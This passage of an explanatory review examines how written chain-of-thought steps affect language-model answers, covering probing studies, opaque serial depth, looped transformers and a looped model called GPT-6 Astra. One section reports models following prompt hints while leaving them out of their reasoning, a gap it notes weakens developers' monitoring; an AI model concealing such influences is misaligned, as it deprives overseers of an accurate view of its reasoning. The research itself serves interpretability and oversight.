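They estimated this potential by having the model complete each partial chain 128 times. They examined chains from six models, using only chains that reached correct answers on problems from AIME, a competition for secondary-school students. The potential rose steadily in only 15% to 45% of these chains, depending on the model. It jumped sharply within a short stretch in 36% to 62% of them, often when a key idea appeared. It dropped sharply in 5% to 41%, often when the chain turned to an approach that did not work.

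One idea can make a problem much easier. An older AIME problem is to find the square root of 28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1. For any whole number n, n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)², so substituting n = 28 quickly gives the answer, 869.

In some chains, the potential stayed near zero until the very end, when the model guessed correctly. This happened in 20% of the correct chains from the smallest Qwen2.5 model but in none from Qwen3-32B. However, steps that leave the potential unchanged can still be useful. For example, a model may need to write out a long multiplication even if it always gets it right.

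Bachmann and colleagues also gave weaker models the beginnings of reasoning chains written by stronger models. As little as 20% of a chain let a weaker model solve problems it had failed. This is good evidence that the content of the written steps matters, because the weaker model received only the text, not the stronger model's internal computation.

### Reading the answer before the model writes it

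A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something, such as an answer, from a model's internal numbers. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used probes to find when models compute the intermediate results of arithmetic problems. In a typical problem, the model has to find A given A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C and C = 1 + 2. The researchers trained a separate probe for every layer and token position. The table shows the best accuracy any probe reached for Qwen2.5-7B on problems of this kind.

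| Value | Operations needed | Before the chain | During the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50.6 | 100 |
| B | 2 | 22.6 | 100 |
| A | 3 | 18.1 | 100 |

The model had apparently made some progress on computing the simplest value as it processed the problem, but the other values became readable only while it generated the steps. All nine models in the study showed this pattern on two-step problems.

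The model might still have stored the answer early in a form that a simple probe can't read. To check this, Kudo and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal states with states from a different problem. Replacing states in the relevant part of the chain often changed the final answer to that of the other problem, while replacing them in the original question had little effect. So for these problems, the answer came from the chain and not from a result the model had stored beforehand.

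Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, copied internal states from a run with written steps into a run with a direct answer. In a very small model, this moved the direct answer towards the one the model gives after reasoning. States from a different word problem had a similar but weaker effect, so part of the effect was not specific to the problem.

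### Easy and hard questions

The written steps matter most where the model fails when it answers directly. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal state just before it began to reason. They tested five models with up to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of two-choice question. The table gives averages over the five models. A probe score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

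| Task | Direct | With steps | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78.4 | 79.6 | 0.996 |
| Acceptable behaviour | 85.8 | 85.6 | 0.996 |
| Plausible sports sentences | 72.2 | 81.5 | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | 68.6 | 78.2 | 0.748 |

On the first two tasks, the answer was almost fully predictable before the first step, and the steps hardly helped. Logical deduction had the largest gain and the least predictable answers. But predictability and gain were only roughly related. Steps helped nearly as much with the sports sentences, where the probe predicted answers well. On logical deduction, the model that gained most from steps, Gemma 2 9B, also had the most predictable answers. Steps can evidently help even when a model already leans towards an answer.

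A model may also follow steps that it doesn't need. When Cox and colleagues gave the models a misleading chain of reasoning about anachronisms, every model changed more than half of its correct answers. Removing the chain had much less effect.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU, whose questions mostly test recall, a probe could usually predict the final answer from the start. When asked what people meant by "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times, although the probe had given its eventual answer a probability above 90% before the reasoning began. On the difficult science questions of GPQA Diamond, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on.

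For DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA, the probe improved at almost the same rate as a second model that read only the text and judged whether the text had reached an answer. For GPT-OSS, the two rates differed noticeably. Some of the text was unnecessary even on hard questions. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe was confident enough reduced the number of tokens by half on GPQA and by 68% on MMLU, while keeping 97% of the accuracy on each.

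Expressions of doubt at least partly reflected real uncertainty. In responses where the probe's confidence was high throughout, 2.0% of steps involved backtracking, reconsideration or a sudden realisation, compared with 4.5% in other responses.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) cautions that a probe may be able to read an answer from a model before the model has decided on it. A probe may also pick up the option the model is about to mention, whether or not the model will choose it.

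Training also affects how much the answer depends on the written steps. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, mostly used tests where writing out steps helps little. Models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's chains changed their initial answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary chat models and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. The chat models often matched the final accuracy of the imitating models, so a model that relies more on its chain doesn't necessarily benefit more from it.

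### Influences that the steps leave out

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts with solved examples that hinted at a particular answer. The models followed the hint but gave other reasons in their chains of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models also leave out such hints, though they mention a direct suggestion more often than a hint hidden in the question's metadata. These omissions also matter for oversight, because developers read chains of thought to monitor what their models are doing.

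Chua and Evans looked only at cases in which a hint had changed the answer. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the professor's influence in 59% of these cases, while the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 did so in 7%. When the hint was a black square next to the suggested answer, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it in 25% of cases. When the user objected and asked "Are you sure?", almost no model acknowledged that this had changed its answer. The 15 models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) all acknowledged implicit cues less often than explicit ones.

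Written steps can omit something that influenced the answer and still be part of the computation that produced it. The model can use a hint in the prompt without writing it down, because the hint remains available to attention at every later token. But writing down an intermediate result may be the only way for the model to return it to the first layer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) measured separately how a hint affects the answer directly and how it does so through the chain. They measured the direct effect by adding the professor's hint to the prompt but keeping the chain the model had written without it. They measured the effect through the chain by removing the hint from the prompt but keeping the chain the model had written with it. These chains never mentioned the hint, yet they still made the hinted answer more likely for all three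 small models on all three tests. On two of the tests, the chain affected Llama 3 8B's answer more than the hint itself did.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, traced this influence sentence by sentence. They took 40 chains in which a reasoning model had followed a professor's wrong suggestion without mentioning it, and moved longer and longer parts of each chain to a prompt without the suggestion. The more of the chain they moved, the more often the model chose the wrong answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The suggestion had affected many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when the prompt included it.

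A hint can also make the answer depend less on the written steps. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), 58% of responses without a hint contained at least one step that mattered to the outcome, compared with 15% of responses with a hint. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found chains that acknowledged the hint but had little effect on the answer. The reasoning models that wrote them already strongly favoured the hinted answer before the first step, and their confidence in it barely changed as they reasoned.

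## How much models can work out without writing steps

If written steps compensate for missing layers, a model with more internal depth should need fewer steps. Testing this requires a measure of depth that applies across model designs. The number of layers is a crude measure because designers group operations into layers differently.

### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a circuit-based measure called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an intermediate result that people can read. An ordinary transformer produces a readable token after every forward pass, so its opaque serial depth is the depth of one pass, however much it writes.

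One way to measure a network's depth is to treat the network as a circuit in which each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a function to one number. The network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The circuit's size can grow only polynomially with the number of weights, which rules out giant lookup tables. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n gates in a row, because the circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.

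A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a depth of 9. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies an activation function, which adds 2 to the depth. The second multiplies, sums four products and applies the function again, which adds 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The output multiplies and sums four products, which adds 1 + 2 = 3.

Nobody can search all possible circuits for a large network, so the published figures are upper bounds. The table gives them for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. T is the number of tokens in the input.

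| Model | Bound for T tokens | Bound at maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the input adds only 20 to the bound for the largest model.

The figures depend heavily on what counts as a gate. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* (2026) lets a gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, and its bound for the smallest Gemma model is 1,954 instead of 4,490. Comparisons between models are therefore more informative than single figures, but they can also mislead. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs two normalisation procedures in each of its 61 layers, and each adds 100 to the depth, for a total of 12,200. The procedures handle only 16 numbers at a time and contain no learned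 weights, so they can't do much reasoning.

The measure is more useful for comparing designs. In the next table, L is the number of layers, D is how many numbers represent each token, and C is the number of reasoning steps a model does in a form people can't read.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows with |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Transformer that repeats all its layers | The same, times the number of repeats |
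| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Transformer that reasons in vectors | C × L × (log T + log D) |
| Model with a lasting memory that people can't read | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

Ordinary transformers get deeper slowly as they get bigger. Redwood Research estimates that the depth of open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters they use per token, so a model that uses 16 times as many is only about twice as deep. Developers who want much more depth have to change the design.

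### Repeating the layers

A looped transformer, also called a model with recurrent depth, runs the same layers several times before it writes each token. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that applies its 22 layers twice, so each token passes through 44 layers. Looping saves the memory that weights for 22 more layers would need, but it takes almost as much computation as running 44 separate layers. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass brought little further gain and made training slower and less stable.

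Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model that can repeat its four middle layers a variable number of times. With two layers before the loop and two after it, 32 loops amount to 132 layers. Raschka reports that accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, levelled off after about eight loops, while results on GSM8K's math word problems and the programming test HumanEval improved with more loops. The first view predicts this difference if word problems and programs need more operations in a row. But the model can also write a chain of thought, so the result doesn't show how many written steps a loop can replace.

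Saunshi and colleagues (2025) found that a model with k layers looped L times did nearly as well as one with k × L separate layers on addition, word problems and a task of following references through a text. It did much better than a model with k layers and no loops. They also proved that a looped transformer can simulate T steps of a chain of thought with T loops. *Beyond Parameters*, another 2025 study that Raschka describes, found that looping barely changed how much a model could memorise but improved its multi-step mathematics. Extra loops therefore seem to add computation rather than knowledge.

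A loop returns a model's whole internal state to an earlier layer, while a written step returns a single token. The loop passes on far more information, but the earlier layers may not be able to use it in that form. This is probably why Zhang and Chen's plain looped transformer failed at two-hop questions.

### Reasoning in vectors

In Coconut, a method from Hao and colleagues (2024), the model reasons without choosing tokens. It uses the vector (list of numbers) from its last layer directly as its next input. Training starts with written chains of thought and replaces their steps with vectors, a few at a time. With 1,000 vector steps, the opaque serial depth would be 1,000 times that of one pass.

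Hao and colleagues tested GPT-2 on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require finding a path through a network of invented categories. The last row of the table is for gradually removing steps, which adds no depth. Deng and colleagues used this method for multiplication.

| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Written steps | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Vectors | 34.1 | 97.0 |
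| Written steps removed gradually | 30.0 | 98.2 |

Vectors did much better than direct answers on both tests. Hao and colleagues suggest that vectors help with ProsQA because a vector can represent several possible next steps at once, while a token commits the model to one. But gradually removing the written steps during training did about as well on ProsQA without any vectors, and it produced about three quarters of the gain on GSM8K. Most of the improvement may therefore come from the order of training rather than the added depth.

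*Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) tests more directly whether models with such feedback write shorter chains. Each new token's input also includes the last layer's state from the previous token. With this change, a one-billion-parameter model wrote shorter chains on a set of competition problems, with equal or better accuracy. Raschka points out that the effect disappeared after the model had learned to follow instructions, and that the study didn't test whether extra ordinary layers would also have shortened the chains.

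### GPT-6 Astra

The largest model that may use recurrent depth is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. Earlier that week, The Information reported that part of the model is a looped transformer. According to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, 2026), several OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

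OpenAI has not published the depth of either model, so the statement gives only the ratio between them. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) infers that Astra probably runs three or four loops. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely but notes that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would fit the statement equally well.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI counts depth for one token or for a whole text. Geiping and colleagues describe a memory-saving method in which the early loops at one token can read what the late loops produced at the previous token. A result can then go through the early loops again at every new token, so the depth grows with the length of the text even if there are few loops. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra does this.

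GPT-6 Astra's direct answers are much better than those of earlier models. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated how long people need for the competition problems that a model solves half the time without reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* estimates roughly 15 to 40 minutes on a wider range of tasks, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. This estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so the calculation adds ten hypothetical benchmarks of very long tasks with assumed scores of zero. Without them, the central estimate is 2.5 hours.

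The individual scores are more informative. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved directly.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 63 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (finding the rule behind coloured grids) | 28 | 92 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| Hashes | 4 | 20 |

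### Questions with several links

Rohan Subramani wrote 24 prompts, most of them questions that require several facts in sequence, and told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to answer immediately. Each model produced 540 answers, at least 20 per prompt, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of them. Astra was never less accurate than Sol.

One group of questions asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A certain airport is named after the inventor, and the questions differ in how they identify the city it serves.

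| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| The national capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

Astra's accuracy fell as the chain grew longer, as expected if its serial computation is limited. With 50 answers to each question, the fall from 70% to 62% could be chance, but the overall decline is clear. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at four or five links when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol's at two or three. Neither model ever decoded a short message in a cipher that the prompt illustrated with one example.

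These questions test both the recall of facts and the ability to combine them. LatentMathBench, another informal test from September 2026, requires almost no knowledge. The model receives starting values for a few variables and a long list of randomly generated instructions such as "b = b − d", and must give the final value of one variable without writing any steps. At a 50% success rate, Astra could handle lists about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, could, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could.

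Some of this lead came from shortcuts. Multiplication and division make certain results more likely than others, so a model can sometimes guess the final value without doing every step. Two later versions of the test prevented this. One used only swaps, and the other used only addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation that can produce any value. All the models did worse on these versions, but Astra still handled lists about three times as long as the other models could.

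### Looping, training, shortcuts and contamination

Contamination, meaning that test problems were in the training data, is the easiest explanation to rule out for some results. The UK AI Security Institute warned that contamination might have inflated the estimate for competition mathematics. Subramani also suspected it, but then got similar results with newly invented questions. Contamination can't explain the LatentMathBench results, because a program generated those problems at random.

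Shortcuts may explain part of the improvement on factual questions. For example, a model might connect Belgrade with the inventor without first identifying the airport. But shortcuts probably account for only a small part of Astra's lead, since most of it remained on the random calculations, which lacked the obvious shortcuts.

Subramani favours looping as an explanation for Astra's lead, since it gives a model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers and passes back more information than a single token can carry. Zhang and Chen's looped transformer failed, which is evidence that looping alone doesn't guarantee better retrieval, although their model was tiny and ran its layers only twice. Better retrieval also can't be the whole explanation, because Astra's lead was just as clear on calculations that involve no stored facts.

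A modest increase in depth could produce a large gain. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate from open models that 1.3 times as many layers double the length of the tasks a model can do directly. The increase from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes is about 3.1 doublings, which would take roughly 2.3 times as many layers (1.3³·¹). That is close to the factor Pachocki mentioned, but he was comparing with GPT-4, and the depth of GPT-5.6 Sol is unknown. Deeper open models also tend to be larger and better trained, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

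The remaining explanation is that recent models are more capable in general. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) attributes their better direct answers to improved pretraining. Subramani objects that this doesn't explain how the models do it, since they must still carry out more steps somewhere. However, training can make room for more steps if it teaches a model to do each one in fewer layers. For example, Bai and colleagues' two-layer transformers differed only in their training, yet some could multiply and others couldn't. Raschka also credits Astra's overall performance mainly to better training methods and data.

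The public evidence isn't enough to distinguish the effect of looping from that of better training. If the reports about Astra's design are correct, both probably contributed to its better direct answers. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control over what it writes in its chain of thought. Astra's direct answers improved along with this control, so OpenAI's view is some evidence that looping didn't improve them either. That evidence is weak, because two abilities can improve together for different reasons.

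### A limit that need not be low

Astra's direct answers do not refute the idea that written steps supply missing serial computation. The theorems behind the first view limit the amount of serial computation in one pass, but that limit can be large. Even for Gemma 3 27B, the bound is 11,662 gates in a row, and a question with seven links needs only seven lookups. A model that fails such a question probably has enough depth in the theoretical sense but has not learned to use it efficiently.

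With parallel methods, a little extra depth can also produce a large gain. If a model combines swaps in pairs, a list three times as long takes only about 1.6 more rounds. Astra's depth could therefore be close to that of earlier models, despite its lead on swaps.

The results would count against the first view if they showed that a model of fixed depth could solve inherently serial problems of any length without writing steps. As far as the tests show, Astra can't do this. It fails on longer chains of facts and solves only a fifth of the hash problems.

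Under this defence, the limit is so high that it predicts little about everyday questions. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, reports that experts on circuits similarly see little use in a bound on depth unless it is very low. The first view predicts that some sufficiently long calculations need written steps, but not whether a given word problem does.

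### What a controlled test would hold fixed

Astra and Sol differ in training data, size and possibly design, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of how many operations a model can do in a row. A controlled test would train models on the same text and vary only that number. This is hard because running the same layers twice also doubles the computation, and adding separate layers adds weights.

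*SMELT* (2026), a study of looped transformers that Raschka summarises, shows how to deal with this. The researchers ran the middle half of the layers twice and made the layers narrower to offset the extra computation. They added experts, which are parts of the feedforward network that only some tokens use, to restore the number of weights, and kept the memory for earlier tokens about the same. The looped models needed an estimated 7% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well. Testing the same models on serial tasks could show whether depth also improves direct answers.

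The prompts would need the same number of tokens, because extra positions help too. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, 500 counting tokens raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 points. The problems would need to be newly generated and free of shortcuts, and all the models would first need to master the single steps. Researchers could then measure the longest calculation each model can do directly and the number of written tokens it needs for longer ones. On the first view, the deeper model should do better on both measures.

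If Astra is looped, OpenAI could run a simpler test by repeating the direct questions on the same model with fewer or more loops. The weights and any contamination would then be identical across runs. The test would work only if the model had trained with different numbers of loops, as Geiping and colleagues' model did. Otherwise, an unfamiliar number of loops could cause failures unrelated to depth.

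## Which tasks gain from written steps and which do not

Most of the tests so far used arithmetic, logic or questions that require linking several facts. On many other tasks, written steps help little or make the answers worse. A good explanation of why steps help should also account for these differences.

### Mathematics and symbols in 2024

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering. Across 1,218 comparisons, written steps raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without.

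"To CoT or not to CoT?" also reports new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, with similar results. Written steps raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a harder set of problems. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in their text or in the model's response.

Sprague and colleagues tested which part of solving a problem benefits from written steps by having models turn each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program. The model then answered directly from the plan, worked through it in steps, or passed it to a tool that could run it. The plan alone usually accounted for less than half of the gain. Working through it in steps gave much better results, and running it with a tool was better still in most cases. Written steps therefore mainly helped models carry out calculations and keep track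 of the results. The calculator that Wei and colleagues gave PaLM in 2022 barely helped, perhaps because it only did the arithmetic in chains the model had already written.

This pattern fits the first view, because later operations in a calculation need the results of earlier ones. It also fits the third, because each operation is easier to learn than the whole calculation. The fourth view explains it only if worked solutions in training text are mostly mathematical.

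The second view fits the evidence less well. It predicts a gain on questions that link separate facts, but written steps did not improve overall performance on MuSiQue, a set of such questions. MuSiQue normally supplies passages that contain the facts, so this may not be a fair test. On StrategyQA, which has questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, ten of the 14 models did improve significantly.

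### Reasoning models outside mathematics

Sprague and colleagues studied prompting, while Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, tested the effect of training for long reasoning. A large model answered the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off, and smaller models learned from one set of responses or the other. The table shows how many points the reasoning responses added, by the size of the smaller model.

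| Task | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, open-ended | +16.4 | +12.5 | +8.1 |
| General, multiple choice | −6.1 | +3.6 | +8.1 |
| Mathematics, open-ended | +4.7 | +15.5 | +21.1 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | +1.3 | +10.6 | +14.7 |

The open-ended general tasks included answering questions about a passage and following detailed instructions. Reasoning clearly helped outside mathematics, but the largest model gained at most about half as much there as it did in mathematics. Reasoning also took a lot of computation, and a larger model trained without it usually did at least as well for the same amount of training computation.

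As with DeepSeek-V4, switching reasoning off doesn't always produce direct answers. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B still averaged 4,062 tokens per competition problem in its "no-think" mode, with 24% accuracy. In its thinking mode, it averaged 11,394 tokens and reached 63%.

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, found gains from written reasoning on everyday requests such as meal plans and essay outlines. They trained pairs of models by reinforcement learning on about 7,500 real prompts, using another model's estimate of human preferences as the reward. One model in each pair had to write out its thinking before replying. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this raised the average score on three chat benchmarks from 35.8 to 44.0, but the creative writing score only from 83.6 to 84.3.

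The gain in chat probably doesn't come from extra serial computation, because a reply is often already hundreds of tokens long and each token can build on the earlier ones. Planning the reply before writing its first sentence probably helps, but none of the four views covers planning in much depth.

Models that other researchers had trained in mathematical reasoning did poorly on the same chat tests. Formal training can also lead a model to reason in the wrong way for a task. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested models on inferences where formal logic and everyday judgement differ. In standard formal logic, for example, an obligation to tell the truth implies an obligation to tell the truth or lie, but people generally reject this inference.

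Reasoning models did very well when logic and everyday judgement agreed, but much worse when the two differed. Related models without reasoning training often matched everyday judgement better when told to think step by step. Asking the reasoning models to use common sense only partly changed their answers. The fourth view fits this result well, since the models seem to have carried over the form of textbook logic to questions where it doesn't belong.

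Questions about what other people believe or intend give mixed results. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), reasoning models beat their non-reasoning counterparts on one benchmark but lost every comparison on another and most on a third.

### Recall of single facts

Written reasoning helps even with questions that require one fact and no chain of inference, such as where the band Oasis played their first gig. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and asked it to supply the fact.

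By this test, frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts when asked ordinary questions. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. It recovered at most 20% of those they hadn't stored, so it seems mainly to help models recall facts they have stored.

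Written steps helped most with facts that the models were worst at recalling directly. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on facts from rarely visited pages and 11.3 on facts from popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on questions that reverse the order of the original text, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, and 12 points on questions that keep the order.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested whether extra computation helps Gemini 2.5 Flash answer factual questions by replacing its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. When the model had one attempt per question, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Ordinary reasoning raised it to 27.9% and 56.9%, so the filler produced roughly 80% of the gain.

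A single "Let me think." helped less than longer filler, so the extra length mattered and not just the switch to reasoning mode. But filler of any length did worse than real reasoning when a question counted as solved if any of up to 100 attempts was correct. On the harder set of questions, more than about 2,000 tokens of filler made the results worse.

To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model had recalled while reasoning and removed any statement that revealed the answer. They then gave the model this list with reasoning switched off. The list restored most of the gain over many attempts and worked much better than meaningless text of similar length. For example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but it could when the list contained the other nine.

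Recalling false facts appears to make wrong answers more likely. On the harder questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when all the recalled facts were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. A gap remained between attempts at the same question, so question difficulty doesn't explain all of the difference.

Extra computation and related facts therefore both seem to improve recall. The first view predicts neither effect, because looking up one fact doesn't require a series of intermediate results. The strict form of the second view is also wrong here, since the training text already connects Oasis with the Boardwalk directly. Its broader idea, that related text can lead a model to the right fact, fits these results much better, as does a version of the fourth view in which the model recreates the kind of article where it learned the fact.

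Current reasoning models may not make full use of written steps when recalling facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), an instruction to think step by step raised GPT-OSS-20B's recall by just over one point on two sets of questions but didn't help with mathematics. Further reinforcement learning on factual questions improved models' recall.

### Chains that are too long

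Even on tasks that benefit from written steps, more steps are not always better. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that accuracy peaks at a reasoning length that depends on the task and the model. According to *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025), the best length is longer for harder problems and shorter for more capable models.

*When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two Qwen2.5 models, one that writes short solutions and one that writes long ones. Within three attempts, the model with short solutions solved 84.3% of a set of school arithmetic problems, and the other solved 79.4%. On competition problems, the model with short solutions solved 22.7%, and the other solved 46.0%. The models also differed in training, so solution length may not be the only reason for these differences.

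One explanation for the peak is that too few steps leave each step too hard, while too many give errors more chances to accumulate. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes an explanation of this kind to Wu and colleagues. This explanation fits the third view and the finding that better models need fewer steps, because they can do more in each one.

When a model attempts the same question several times, its longer attempts also tend to be less accurate. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), the longest chains were on average 5.4 to 18.8 points less accurate than randomly chosen ones, depending on the model. But the extra length may be a result of difficulty rather than the cause of the errors, since a model that is stuck tends to keep writing. Boizard and colleagues found that chains leading to wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times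 as long as those leading to right answers. When they stopped long chains early, accuracy fell, so the extra text helped somewhat.

Some models reach the right answer, then continue reasoning and end with a wrong one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) calculates that accuracy would be higher if each chain stopped at the first point where the model would answer correctly. That higher accuracy is an upper limit on what better stopping could achieve, because finding that point requires knowing the answer.

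### Irrelevant details and familiar puzzles

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) tested the effect of length more directly by telling models how much to reason. In one task, models had to count the fruits in a question that mentioned an apple and an orange along with irrelevant statistics or computer code. Claude Opus 4 almost always answered correctly without reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to about 85–90% when the distraction was statistics and about 80% when it was code.

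The measured effect of reasoning length can depend on whether the model or the researchers set that length. When DeepSeek-R1 chose its own length, its accuracy with five distracting statistics fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest. Accuracy did not fall this way when the researchers set the amount of reasoning, so the longest responses were probably often those in which the model's reasoning had already gone wrong.

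In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, it gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Showing the model examples of other students and their grades largely corrected this. Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on GSM8K or other standard arithmetic tests.

The first view doesn't explain these failures, because a model that writes extra steps can still do any computation it could do without them. The fourth view explains one of the failures particularly well. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles, such as one that described the chance of a shared birthday among people in a room and then asked how many rooms there were. Models often recognised the puzzle and tried to solve it instead of answering "one". OpenAI's o3 did better when irrelevant details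 made the puzzle harder to recognise.

### A model in which steps help, level off or harm

Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, studied a case simple enough to solve mathematically. The model sees L examples of a linear relationship and has to estimate its D unknown coefficients, w. At each step it writes a new estimate, ŵ, which it then uses to make the next one:

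ŵₜ₊₁ = ŵₜ + (D/L) A X(y − Xᵀŵₜ)

X contains the inputs of the examples and y their outputs, so the expression in brackets is the error of the current estimate on the examples. The matrix A turns this error into a correction. The model learns A in pretraining from M different tasks, each of which it answers in a single step. At test time it repeats that step. If it starts from zero, the remaining error after t steps is

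w − ŵₜ = (I − (D/L) A X Xᵀ)ᵗ w

Each step therefore multiplies the error by the same matrix, which can shrink some parts of the error while enlarging others. Suppose each step halves the part that initially accounts for 99% of the squared error, but overshoots on the rest and multiplies it by −1.1. The squared error falls to 2.5% of its initial value after four steps, then rises, and after 25 steps is larger than it was at the start.

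The outcome depends on the number of pretraining tasks and the number of examples in the prompt:

| Pretraining tasks | Examples in the prompt | Effect of more steps |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Any number | The error may fall at first but eventually grows |
| Enough | Fewer than the coefficients | The error levels off above zero |
| Enough | More than the coefficients | The error falls exponentially towards zero |

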